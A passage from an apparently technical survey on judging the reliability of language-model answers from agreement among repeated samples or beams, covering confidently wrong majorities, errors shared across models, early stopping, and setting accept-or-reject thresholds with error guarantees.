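A user can't calculate d, because there are too many missing texts. Fadeeva and colleagues therefore put in the largest values that d and σ can take, 1 and 1/2, which gives

$$m_B>1-\frac{1}{2\sqrt M}$$

For ten beams, the threshold is about 84% of the probability. It is only a rough guide because σ can be well below 1/2, though it is presented as sufficient for any distribution. For example, suppose ten beams hold 90% of the probability and all agree with the answer given, while every text outside the beams disagrees. The beams' squared error is then 0.01, slightly more than the 0.009 expected from ten samples.

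Only 22.7% of the TriviaQA questions met the threshold. The share ranged from 40.9% for two-token answers to 2.2% for answers of six or more tokens. Beam search can also do better below the threshold if the texts it misses agree with the answer about as much as the texts it finds.

Beam search also finds likely alternatives that sampling misses by chance. In one example, Gemma assigned a 15% probability to tuberculosis as the cause of a singer's death, but none of ten samples included it. Ten samples would miss an answer with that probability about 19% of the time.

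Fadeeva and colleagues tested three models, each as a raw text predictor and as an assistant, on six sets of questions. They measured how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as a user rejects the least certain ones. A score of 0 is no better than rejecting at random, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Probability of the greedy text | Agreement, ten samples | Agreement, ten beams |
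|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, raw | 0.410 | 0.505 | 0.543 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, assistant | 0.344 | 0.379 | 0.417 |
| Gemma 3 4B, raw | 0.471 | 0.630 | 0.650 |
| Gemma 3 4B, assistant | 0.292 | 0.206 | 0.252 |
| Qwen 3 8B, raw | 0.376 | 0.477 | 0.478 |
| Qwen 3 8B, assistant | 0.289 | 0.327 | 0.355 |

Beam search did at least slightly better than sampling for every model, though some of the gains were smaller than the margins of error, which were roughly 0.02 to 0.07. For the Gemma assistant, the probability of the greedily decoded text beat both agreement scores. Combining this probability with agreement raised the model's score to 0.345.

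Changing the temperature didn't close the gap. In a smaller test on TriviaQA with the raw Gemma model, samples scored 0.703 at temperature 0.7, 0.742 at 1 and 0.718 at 1.5, compared with 0.771 for beams. The samples' weights partly corrected for the temperature.

Beam search got most of its benefit with about five beams on TriviaQA and two on a multiple-choice test. Its advantage nearly disappeared on answers of about seven tokens or more. All the tests used outputs of at most 20 tokens, so they don't measure how well beam search works for long reasoning. In long reasoning, ten beams would usually cover only a tiny share of the probability, and many would differ by just a few words.

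The method also requires token probabilities, which many hosted services do not provide. Fadeeva and colleagues note that the confidence score takes almost no extra computation when the software already uses beam search to produce the answer.

### Choosing by access and answer length

The best rule depends mainly on what the provider lets a user see and change. The suggestions below are starting points to test on questions with known answers. A vote-share cutoff chosen under one rule should not be reused under another, because the same share can mean different things under different rules.

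| What the user can do | Short answers | Long answers or reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Call a model with fixed settings | Repeat the original question; add rewordings if they help in a test | Repeat the question and compare only the final answers |
| Set the temperature but see only text | Choose a temperature on labelled questions, or mix temperatures from 0.1 to 1 if there are none; no truncation | Temperature 0.7 to 1, with truncation only if the text becomes incoherent |
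| Get only greedy answers | Reword the question, but keep the answer to the original | The same, though the tests of rewording used multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions |
| See token probabilities and run beam search | Five to ten beams, weighted by probability | Sample instead, because the beams cover too little |
| Run an open reasoning model | The developer's recommended settings | The developer's recommended settings, because low temperatures can cause loops |

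## When a model repeats the same wrong answer

Repeated samples from one model use independent random draws, but any error in what the model learned is common to all of them.

Suppose a question has two equally plausible answers and ten witnesses, each right 60% of the time regardless of what the others say. If all ten agree, the odds that they are right are (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. Now suppose a model gives the same answer to a question every time, and is right on 60% of such questions. After ten matching samples, the odds that the model is right are 3 to 2, the same as after one.

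### How often a large majority is wrong

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how far users can trust an answer that a large majority of samples agree on. For a course assignment, 53 graduate students each asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models a share of 394 questions, drawing 50 answers per question at temperature 1. The students collected 265,000 answers in total. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, and AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

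The table shows the GPQA results and the rank correlations for both tests. The rank correlation measures whether the majority answer tends to be right more often on questions with higher vote shares, and 0 means no relationship. The "below 80%" column is approximate because it is calculated from rounded figures.

| Model | Results with 80% agreement or more | Wrong at 80% or more | Wrong below 80% | Rank correlation, GPQA | Rank correlation, AIME |
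|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% | 70% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% | 68% | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 59% | 28% | 62% | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 65% | 0.20 | 0.31 |

When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a GPQA question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time, with a 95% interval of 40% to 56%. Over all GPQA questions it was wrong 52% of the time, so the risk of error was only slightly lower when agreement was strong. GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate on the same questions, but agreement among its answers was more informative because they agreed less often when the majority was wrong.

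Ding tested twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, and found rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.59 between the majority answer's vote share and whether that answer was right. The relationship is slightly stronger than these figures suggest, because an answer is either right or wrong, which keeps the maximum possible correlation below 1. If every question has a different vote share and half the majority answers are right, the maximum is about 0.87. For GPT-4.1 on AIME, where 17% were right, it is about 0.65.

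Many of the errors also persisted when the prompt changed. On average, 2.5 students ran each question under a given condition, each with their own wording. A model was confidently wrong on a question if at least 80% of its samples agreed and at most 30% were correct. GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who ran the question on 28% of GPQA questions.

The data have several weaknesses. Students may have shared code, and nobody logged the exact model versions or dates. Ding later reran 48 questions on fixed versions. GPT-4.1 and mini had the same majority accuracy, 48%, and GPT-4.1 again had the higher average vote share, 0.89 against 0.82. The rerun was too small to confirm the difference in calibration. Some GPQA questions also appear to be ambiguous or to have wrong answer keys, which makes the models look more confidently wrong than they are. All three models are old, and none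 was a reasoning model.

In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used the same data to test whether independent draws from a shared preference could explain agreement on wrong answers. They simulated votes with independent samples and measured how much of the agreement behind wrong majorities the simulation reproduced. It reproduced only 34% to 55% of that agreement when wrong answers were spread evenly over the wrong options. Using the preferences the model had shown on each question in other students' runs raised this to 81% to 93% on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME.

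Differences between the students' runs could explain the rest. When Zhang, Tang and colleagues ran five open-weight models themselves under one fixed procedure, the simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement on both tests. So a stable preference for one wrong answer is enough to produce most wrong majorities, but the analysis doesn't show where that preference comes from.

### Agreement on a position

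On a multiple-choice test, a model may repeat an answer partly because of where the option appears. Ding took 48 GPQA questions, reordered the options twice, and drew 50 answers for each order. GPT-4.1 mini's majority accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and GPT-4.1's fell from 46% to 39%. The intervals overlap, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

The models' preferred answers changed more clearly with the order of the options. GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer had the same content under every order on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's did on 56%. Both models also chose option D about 15% or 16% of the time, whatever text it contained, compared with 25% for an even split.

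A user can detect this habit by shuffling the options before each sample and counting votes by the answer's content instead of its letter. If a model tends to pick the third option, fifty votes for C will be spread over four answers. Shuffling works like the rewordings described earlier, but without the risk of changing the question's meaning.

An option's position seems to matter less for stronger models, at least on questions they usually answer correctly. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, reordered the options on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points for six large reasoning models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1. All six got at least 93% right in the original order, so there were few questions where a bias toward one position could decide the answer.

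### How post-training narrows the answers

Post-training may explain some of the excess agreement, because rewarding the answers people prefer can concentrate a model's probability on one of them. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) looked for this effect on TruthfulQA's 790 questions about common misconceptions, drawing ten answers to each at temperature 1 from Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. A program put two answers in the same group if their two-character sequences overlapped by at least 40%. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers landed in one group.

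On questions where all the sampled answers match, semantic entropy is always zero, so its AUROC is 0.500 by construction. Token entropy reached 0.603. It measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are, averaged over a single greedy answer, so it can still vary across these questions.

An AUROC of 0.603 is still weak, though a judge model with 3 billion parameters labelled the answers for correctness, and labelling mistakes may have made the comparison less accurate. Over all 790 questions, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.599 and semantic entropy 0.548.

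Averaging entropy over all tokens works less well when the answer follows long reasoning. Bahuguna measured the average entropy of responses of about 600 tokens on GPQA Diamond, where the answer is a single letter. Leaving that letter out changed the average by only 0.0005 nats, so the average depended almost entirely on the rest of the text.

Liu then used 200 of the questions to compare models at different stages of training. In the table, "example answers" means supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. "Preference training" means direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one in each pair more probable.

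| Model | Training | All ten answers in one group | Average number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Text prediction only | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B | Full post-training | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Full post-training | 5.5% | 7.27 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Full post-training | 1.0% | 7.87 |
| Mistral-7B | Text prediction only | 0% | 9.28 |
| Mistral-7B-SFT | Example answers | 1.5% | 8.63 |
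| Zephyr-7B | Example answers, then preference training | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Text prediction only | 0% | 9.46 |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | Example answers | 0% | 9.02 |
| Tulu-3-8B | Example answers, preference training and reinforcement learning | 0.5% | 9.31 |

The same procedure produced both figures, and the gap between the two Qwen versions is large, but grouping by shared text probably exaggerates the difference. An average of 9.26 groups from ten answers suggests that the program often separated different wordings of the same answer.

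The evidence that preference training in particular reduces variety is weak. In the Mistral-to-Zephyr sequence, the number of single-group questions rose from 3 to 8 out of 200, and the average number of groups fell by about the same amount at each stage. In the Tulu sequence, the final stage slightly increased variety. The differences between families suggest that the effect depends on the training recipe, so a user has to measure it for each model.

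Changing the decoding rule did not restore the variety:

| Rule, Qwen3-14B | All ten answers in one group |
|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 28.5% |
| Temperature 1, nucleus p = 0.95 | 30.0% |
| Temperature 1, nucleus p = 0.9 | 33.5% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 30.0% |

Neither truncation nor a lower temperature is likely to help. The increase from 28.5% to 33.5% is ten questions, and the 95% interval for the second figure (27% to 40%) includes the first. A higher temperature helped only partly. In a test on 50 questions with five answers each, the rate fell from 62% at temperature 0.3 to 38% at 1.5.

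These percentages depend heavily on how the program groups the answers. On the full set, grouping by embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) raised the single-group rate from 40% to 79%. On the 200 questions where grouping by shared text gave a rate of 28.5%, grouping by entailment, the usual method for semantic entropy, gave 6% to 9%. The rate also depends on answer length. On 50 questions, it fell from 32% to 8% when the limit was raised from 40 tokens to 200.

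Some of the figures contradict each other. The single-group rate reportedly rises from 28% to 55% as the required overlap increases from 0.3 to 0.5, but a stricter requirement should lower it. Mistral-7B-Instruct's rate is 1.0% at an overlap of 0.4, but 63% at 0.6 in a separate test on 30 questions. Liu, an independent researcher, is the paper's only author. Until someone repeats the work, the direction of the Qwen result is more trustworthy than any of the exact rates.

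### What changes when a model reasons first

Reasoning makes wrong answers rarer, but also more likely to repeat. Althoubi compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, which changes nothing about what the models have learned. The measure was the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match:

$$C=\sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here n is the number of wrong samples and n_a is the number that give wrong answer a. If five samples are wrong and four of them give the same answer, C is 12/20, or 0.6.

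Turning reasoning on raised this chance in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks). For the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA Diamond and from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500. Althoubi also found the rise when comparing only questions that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode, so it isn't only because the questions still answered wrongly with reasoning are harder. At the same time, the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average.

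The probability of the final answer token doesn't solve the problem. When the 8-billion-parameter model reasoned first, a higher probability on that token was a sign of error. Bahuguna found something similar in Qwen2.5-7B, which reasons briefly before answering. Even samples that disagreed with the majority typically favored their own letter over the next option by odds of at least 780 million to one. As with the content-moderation classifiers described earlier, the reasoning had apparently already determined the answer.

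More samples can help only if the right answer is among them. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) had three open reasoning models each answer 150 recent competition problems 16 times. The majority answer was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the correct answer was among the 16 in only 43% of cases (95% interval 32% to 56%), so in the other 57% no method of choosing among the samples could have found it.

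On easier questions, many errors are still random. Ku sampled five answers to each of the 1,037 law test questions and found that six large reasoning models each gave the same answer all five times on 89% to 95% of them. Ku concludes that these models' mistakes typically repeat in all five samples, but most of GPT-5's did not. Its first answer was wrong on about 28 questions, and a majority vote corrected 18 of them without making any correct answer wrong.

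Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on financial questions. They altered each question rather than repeating it unchanged, for example by paraphrasing it, translating it or adding irrelevant text, and scored how consistent the answers stayed. Sixty percent of the wrong answers had a consistency score of at least 0.8.

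That figure is less alarming given that about 90% of all answers were that consistent. In the same counts, 6% of the consistent answers were wrong, compared with 34% of the less consistent ones. Consistency therefore helped predict whether an answer was correct, but a user who checked only the less consistent answers would have missed most of the errors.

### Errors that different models share

Asking a second model helps less if it learned the same mistake. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. The expected rate in the table is the rate we would see by chance if each model kept its usual preference for certain answer letters.

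| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 50% | 27% |

The difference is statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. The samples are small, and faulty questions would produce the same pattern, because two models that gave the correct answer would both be marked wrong.

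Zhang, Gondara and Novikova found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong on 159 of 4,264 items, 3.5 times as many as expected if their errors were independent. Some of that excess arises because some questions are hard for both models. Suppose a tenth of the questions are hard, and each model fails a random half of those and none of the others. Both models will then fail on about 2.5% of all questions, ten times the 0.25% expected from independent errors, even if they share no misconceptions.

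A fairer comparison uses only questions that both models miss and measures how often they choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did this with public benchmark results. Across more than 350 models, two models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong, according to a summary by Zhang, Tang and colleagues. Agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or architecture, and between more accurate models. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both missed.

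Almost every model tends to choose certain wrong options. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by using the other models in its study to estimate how often wrong answers to a question match. It also draws five samples from each model, so that one unlucky draw doesn't count as a shared error.

Voting between models helps less when they make the same errors. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right 98% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

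The same applies to averaging numerical forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If n forecasts have equally large errors with correlation ρ, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For three forecasts at 0.77, that is about 1.2. Some correlation is unavoidable, because all the forecasters face the same unpredictable events. Human forecasters face them too, however, and their errors typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3.

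Checking an answer by a different method may help more than sampling more answers. Ma and Zhang had each model write eight programs to solve the problem, ran them, and replaced the majority answer when at least six programs agreed on another one. This corrected 2.6 answers per 100 and made no correct answers wrong. Sampling eight more answers from the same model without programs rarely changed the result. Adding eight answers from a more accurate model could improve a weaker model's vote, but when the weaker model was the 8-billion-parameter one, the stronger model's eight answers were more accurate alone than combined with the weaker model's.

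### Where agreement still helps

Agreement predicted correctness better than chance in all twelve of Ding's conditions. On GPQA, for every model in the first table, majority answers with less than 80% agreement were wrong more often than those with higher agreement, with error rates of 62% to 70%. Low agreement is therefore a useful warning even for GPT-4.1, whose high agreement is only weak evidence that an answer is correct. In a test of GPT-4.1 mini on 50 GPQA questions, other confidence measures ranked answers no better than vote share did. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for vote share, 0.21 for the model's stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability it assigned to its answer being true, all with wide intervals.

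Agreement among a model's repeated answers can be a poor sign of accuracy when the model is close to guessing. Bahuguna found that Llama-3-8B, which got 27% of GPQA Diamond questions right when it answered once, got 29% right where at least 75% of its repeated answers agreed and 30% right where less than 50% did. Qwen2.5-7B, which got 34% right when it answered once, got 53% right in the high-agreement group and 34% in the low-agreement group.

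Sampling can also stop once the answers reach a consensus, which saves computation. In Ding's simulation, this rule used about 20 samples per question instead of 50, and the majority was wrong just as often, 60.3% of the time. The vote share at the stopping point overstates the true agreement, for the reason given earlier, so the rule is better for choosing an answer than for measuring confidence.

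Sending questions with low agreement to a more expensive model worked less well. In Ding's simulation, this approach got at most 36% of GPQA questions right, compared with 34% when questions were sent on at random and 40% when GPT-4.1 mini answered everything. The questions with low agreement were harder, but GPT-4.1, the expensive model at the end of the chain, got only 33% right when it answered every question.

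## Deciding which answers to accept

An answer that gets nine votes out of ten may have a 5% chance of being wrong on one task and a 40% chance on another, so anyone who wants to act on a vote share has to check how often answers with that share are wrong on questions from the same task.

### From vote share to error rate

Suppose a company wants a model to answer customers' questions and to pass the doubtful ones to its staff. It picks 200 recent questions at random, draws ten answers to each with the settings it plans to use, and has an expert mark each majority answer right or wrong. The results in this invented example are:

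| Samples that agree | Questions | Majority right | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 100 | 88 | 12% |
| 7 to 9 of 10 | 60 | 39 | 35% |
| 6 or fewer | 40 | 12 | 70% |

The company can now choose a threshold, the lowest vote share at which it will accept an answer. Two numbers describe each choice. Coverage is the share of all questions that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among the answers it accepts. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) writes them as

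$$\text{coverage}=P(\text{accept}) \qquad \text{selective risk}=E[\text{loss}\mid\text{accept}]$$

where the loss here is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The intervals in the next table are 95% Wilson intervals.

| Accept | Coverage | Wrong answers accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only unanimous answers | 50% | 12 of 100 | 12% (7% to 20%) |
| 70% agreement or more | 80% | 33 of 160 | 21% (15% to 28%) |
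| Everything | 100% | 61 of 200 | 30.5% (25% to 37%) |

If the company needs an error rate of 5%, none of these thresholds is good enough. Even for unanimous answers, the lower end of the interval for the error rate is 7%, so labelling more questions is unlikely to change this conclusion. Drawing 50 answers instead of 10 might help a little, because an answer with a probability of 0.9 appears in all 10 samples 35% of the time but in all 50 samples 0.5% of the time. However, drawing more answers can't remove errors that the model repeats every time.

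The choice can also be based on costs. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this approach to Chow, who in 1970 derived rules that weigh the cost of an error against the cost of declining to answer. Suppose a wrong answer costs the company four times as much as having staff, who are always right, handle the question. The company should then accept a group of answers only if fewer than a quarter of them are wrong. Staff should handle the 60 answers that the looser threshold adds, because 35% of those are wrong, even though the average error rate in the table is only 21%. If each staff answer costs 1 unit, accepting only unanimous answers costs 148 units, accepting answers with at least 70% agreement costs 172, and sending everything to staff costs 200.

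### A threshold that holds on new questions

An observed error rate of 12% could come from a true rate of 18%. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, add a safety margin in four steps:

1. Run the model on labelled questions and record each answer's uncertainty score and whether it was right.
2. Fix a short list of candidate thresholds before looking at those results.
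3. For each threshold, calculate an upper limit on the true error rate among accepted answers.
4. Use the loosest threshold whose upper limit meets the target. If none does, report that the target is unattainable.

The simpler of their two upper limits is

$$\frac{w}{n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where w of the n accepted answers are wrong, K is the number of candidate thresholds, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With three thresholds and δ = 0.05, the limit for unanimous answers in the example is 26%. The other version uses the exact binomial distribution and gives a tighter 21%. For answers with at least 70% agreement, the exact limit is 28%. A company with a target of 25% would therefore have to insist on unanimity, although the looser threshold had an observed error rate of only 21%.

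Certifying a low error rate requires many labeled answers. Even if every accepted answer is right, certifying an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 accepted answers for a single threshold and 80 for a list of three thresholds.

Dong and Shinnou tested the method on seven open models, using semantic entropy from ten samples as the score. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-14B was wrong 8.8% of the time overall. With a 5% target and the exact limit, it answered 62% of the questions and was wrong on 4.0% of those. Qwen2.5-3B, which was wrong 16.3% of the time, had no valid threshold in 34 of 100 random splits of the data, and in the others it answered only 24% of the questions. These error rates look low for such small models, probably because the test counted any answer sufficiently similar to the reference as right. The guarantee covers only errors as the test labels them, so the error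 rate could exceed the target under a stricter test.

Under the guarantee, finding no threshold also counts as a success. For Vicuna-13B on another test, only 14 of 100 splits produced a threshold for the 5% target, and the average error in those 14 was 5.5%. A threshold that only just passes on one set of labels is worth testing again on another set.

The experiments also took a shortcut that the proof doesn't cover. Instead of testing a short list of thresholds fixed in advance, the published procedure tries every observed score, doesn't correct for the number tried, and keeps the loosest that passes, even if a stricter one failed. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact counterexample for a related rule, in which the loosest threshold that passes on the sample misses the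 target on new data. The error rate among accepted answers can fall as well as rise as the threshold loosens, so a search over many thresholds can select one that passed only by chance. The paper's remedy uses separate parts of the labelled data to propose thresholds, certify a safe one, and decide how far to loosen it. The method often can't loosen the threshold much when the safety margin is small.

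### When to measure again

All these guarantees depend on future questions resembling the labelled ones and on the model and decoding rule staying the same. A new model version, prompt or temperature can change how often answers with a given vote share are correct, so the company has to repeat the measurement after any such change.

A change in the mix of questions can also raise the error rate, and it is harder to notice. Suppose 70 of the 100 unanimous answers are about billing, with 2 wrong, and 30 are about contract law, with 10 wrong. If the accepted answers shift to an even split between the two subjects, the error rate rises from 12% to about 18%, even though the model hasn't changed. Labelling a few random accepted answers every month would catch large shifts, and setting a separate threshold for each subject would make the system less sensitive to the mix.

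### Stopping once the answers agree

Taking ten samples per question is wasteful when the first few make the winning answer clear. Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, proposed checking after every sample whether the leading answer is likely to stay ahead. If the top two answers have v₁ and v₂ votes, their rule models the leader's true share of those votes with a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution, and stops sampling when the share has a probability above 0.95 of being more than one half. This probability is 0.94 at three votes to none and 0.97 at four to none, so sampling stops after four samples if they all agree. With one dissenting vote, the leader needs six votes.

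With a maximum of 40 samples at temperature 0.7, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed an average of 10.0 and was 76.2% accurate, compared with 76.4% when it always drew 40. Vicuna-13B, which was less accurate, needed an average of 21.7.

The rule checks repeatedly and can stop at a lucky moment, so the 0.95 is not a guaranteed level of confidence. If two answers are equally likely, the first four samples still agree one time in eight. Early stopping also makes a unanimous vote easier to reach. An answer with a probability of 0.8 gets four votes out of four 41% of the time, but ten out of ten only 11% of the time. A company that stops early therefore has to set its threshold for accepting answers using labelled questions sampled in the same way.

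Stopping once the remaining draws can't affect the outcome saves samples without changing any decision. If an answer is accepted only when all ten samples agree, sampling can stop at the first disagreement. A question whose two answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would then need about three samples on average instead of ten.

*BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares many rules for when to stop sampling. It tests them on the same stored answers, 16 from Qwen2.5-7B for each of 80 GSM8K questions and 80 MATH questions. ESC, one of the older rules, stops once all the samples in a small batch agree. The BARS rule estimates the gap between the top two answers, and it can also decline to answer when that gap looks too small to settle within the budget.

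| Rule | GSM8K answered | Accuracy | Samples | MATH answered | Accuracy | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 16 | 100% | 88.8% | 16 | 100% | 73.8% | 16 |
| ESC, batches of 3 | 100% | 88.8% | 4.3 | 100% | 73.8% | 6.0 |
| BARS | 81.2% | 93.8% | 6.2 | 50.0% | 82.5% | 7.8 |

ESC matched the full vote with about 25% to 40% of the samples. BARS was more accurate on the questions it answered, but the confidence intervals overlap. Of the 40 MATH questions BARS declined, the full vote would have got 26 right and 14 wrong. Of the 15 it declined on GSM8K, the full vote would have got 10 right and 5 wrong. BARS therefore withheld about two correct answers for each error it avoided. Its abstract describes the declined MATH questions as ones the model can't solve, which these counts contradict.

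**Stopping with a guarantee.** Some rules guarantee a limit on the chance of accepting an answer that isn't the model's most probable one. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase et al., 2026) does this with a running bet. The user names an answer in advance and starts with a stake of 1. In a simplified version, each vote for that answer multiplies the stake by 1.5, and each vote for its rival halves it. If the rival is at least as probable, the stake has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the user checks. Reaching 20 takes eight straight votes (1.5⁸ ≈ 26), twice as many as the Beta rule needs, and the full method also has to allow for answers that haven't appeared yet.

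Close contests between answers require many more samples. Liu and colleagues calculate that the guaranteed version of BARS needs roughly 1,600 to 2,000 samples when the top two answers are 40 percentage points apart, so they ran the model tests above without the guarantee. Both BARS and CITE certify only which answer the model would give most often, not whether that answer is true.

Using the model's probabilities for each answer, instead of only counting votes, can reduce the number of samples needed. In *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each chain of reasoning contributes the probabilities of all the answer options, such as 0.26, 0.43, 0.21 and 0.10, instead of one vote. For three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this method needed 46% to 96% fewer chains on a multiple-choice benchmark than rules that count votes. The gain disappears if every chain ends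 with nearly all its probability on one option, because the probabilities then contain no more information than the vote. As earlier sections described, this is common after a model has reasoned.

### Learning confidence from pairs of answers

Early stopping still requires several answers to each new question. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) move the repeated sampling to a preparation stage that requires no labels, so the model only has to answer each new question once.

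For each practice question, the model gives two independent answers, and the software records only whether they match. The chance of a match is the first answer's vote share, which is the probability that the model gives that answer again. A single comparison gives little information about this probability, but averaging over many questions estimates its typical value. Suppose 100 first answers have a token probability score near 0.8, and 62 of them match the second answer to the same question. The software then assigns a confidence of 0.62 to new answers with that score. It fits these averages with a step function that never falls as the score rises.

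The score can be the token probability or the output of a small model trained on the main model's internal state. Zollo and colleagues tested both on nine open reasoning models and five sets of questions, using 400 practice questions per set. The table gives averages over 36 combinations of model and question set. Lower is better for calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score, and higher is better for AUROC.

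| Source of confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Model's stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| Pairs, correcting the token probability | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| Pairs, with a learned score | 0.083 | 0.162 | 0.685 |
| Agreement with 100 new samples | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |
| Same method trained on correctness labels | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 |

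Using pairs of answers removes most of the calibration error but improves the ranking of answers much less, and accept-or-reject decisions depend on that ranking. Correcting the token probability leaves its AUROC almost unchanged, and using five practice answers per question raises the learned score's AUROC only to 0.708. Repeatedly sampling answers to each new question ranks them far better but takes a hundred times as much compute.

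The method learns how often the model repeats itself, so it assigns high confidence to errors the model always repeats. It is also less reliable on unfamiliar questions. When the practice questions came from one mathematics benchmark and the test questions from another, the corrected token probability had an ECE of 0.140, worse than the raw probability's 0.101. The learned score did better, with an ECE of 0.095. A company that has already labelled 400 questions could train on those labels instead, which gave better calibration and ranking than training on pairs.

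### Asking the model how sure it is

Stated confidence is the signal that takes the least compute, because the model only has to write a number from 0 to 100. But small models tend to write nearly the same number every time. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that assistants with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time under a simple prompt, whether they were right or wrong.

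*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, across 30 experimental conditions, agreement between samples had about twice the resolution of stated confidence but took about ten times as much computation. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between answers with high and low scores. The paper advises against using stated confidence alone to decide which answers to pass on.

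On Ding's 50 GPQA questions, vote share had the higher rank correlation, but stated confidence gave a lower error rate on average across levels of coverage (0.30 against 0.44, with wide intervals). On AIME, the software could read a stated confidence for only 3 of 50 questions. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the choice of measurement can change whether stated confidence or token probability looks better, even for identical answers. Users should therefore compare signals at the coverage they need.

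A related method, P(True), shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is true. The score is the probability the model assigns to the token "True". In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), Phi-2 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.06 to 0.08 with P(True) on a set of science questions, compared with 0.13 using the average token probability of the answer. A small DeepSeek reasoning model still had an ECE above 0.3 with P(True).

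### Token probabilities

The probability of the answer text takes no extra computation to obtain when the software reports it. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, combined the probabilities of the few most probable of ten texts and got an average AUROC of 0.739 on older open models. Using only the most probable text gave 0.715, and semantic entropy gave 0.618.

The comparison put semantic entropy at a disadvantage, because its ten texts came from a form of beam search instead of random draws. The new score also had a cutoff tuned on about 100 labelled examples for each model and dataset. The more useful result is that the probability of one text performed nearly as well as the combined score. Bahuguna's measurements showed that, for long reasoning, an average over all the tokens gives little information about the final answer.

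### Checks from outside the model

In the 200-question example, agreement alone could not lower the error rate to 5%, but adding an outside check might. Suppose a check passes 95% of the right answers and 25% of the wrong ones. Of the 100 unanimous answers, about 84 right ones and 3 wrong ones would pass, for an error rate of about 3.5% at 43% coverage. But the company would need to test the check on more than these 200 questions. If the check passed 3 of the 12 wrong answers, its true rate of passing wrong answers could be anywhere from 9% to 53%.

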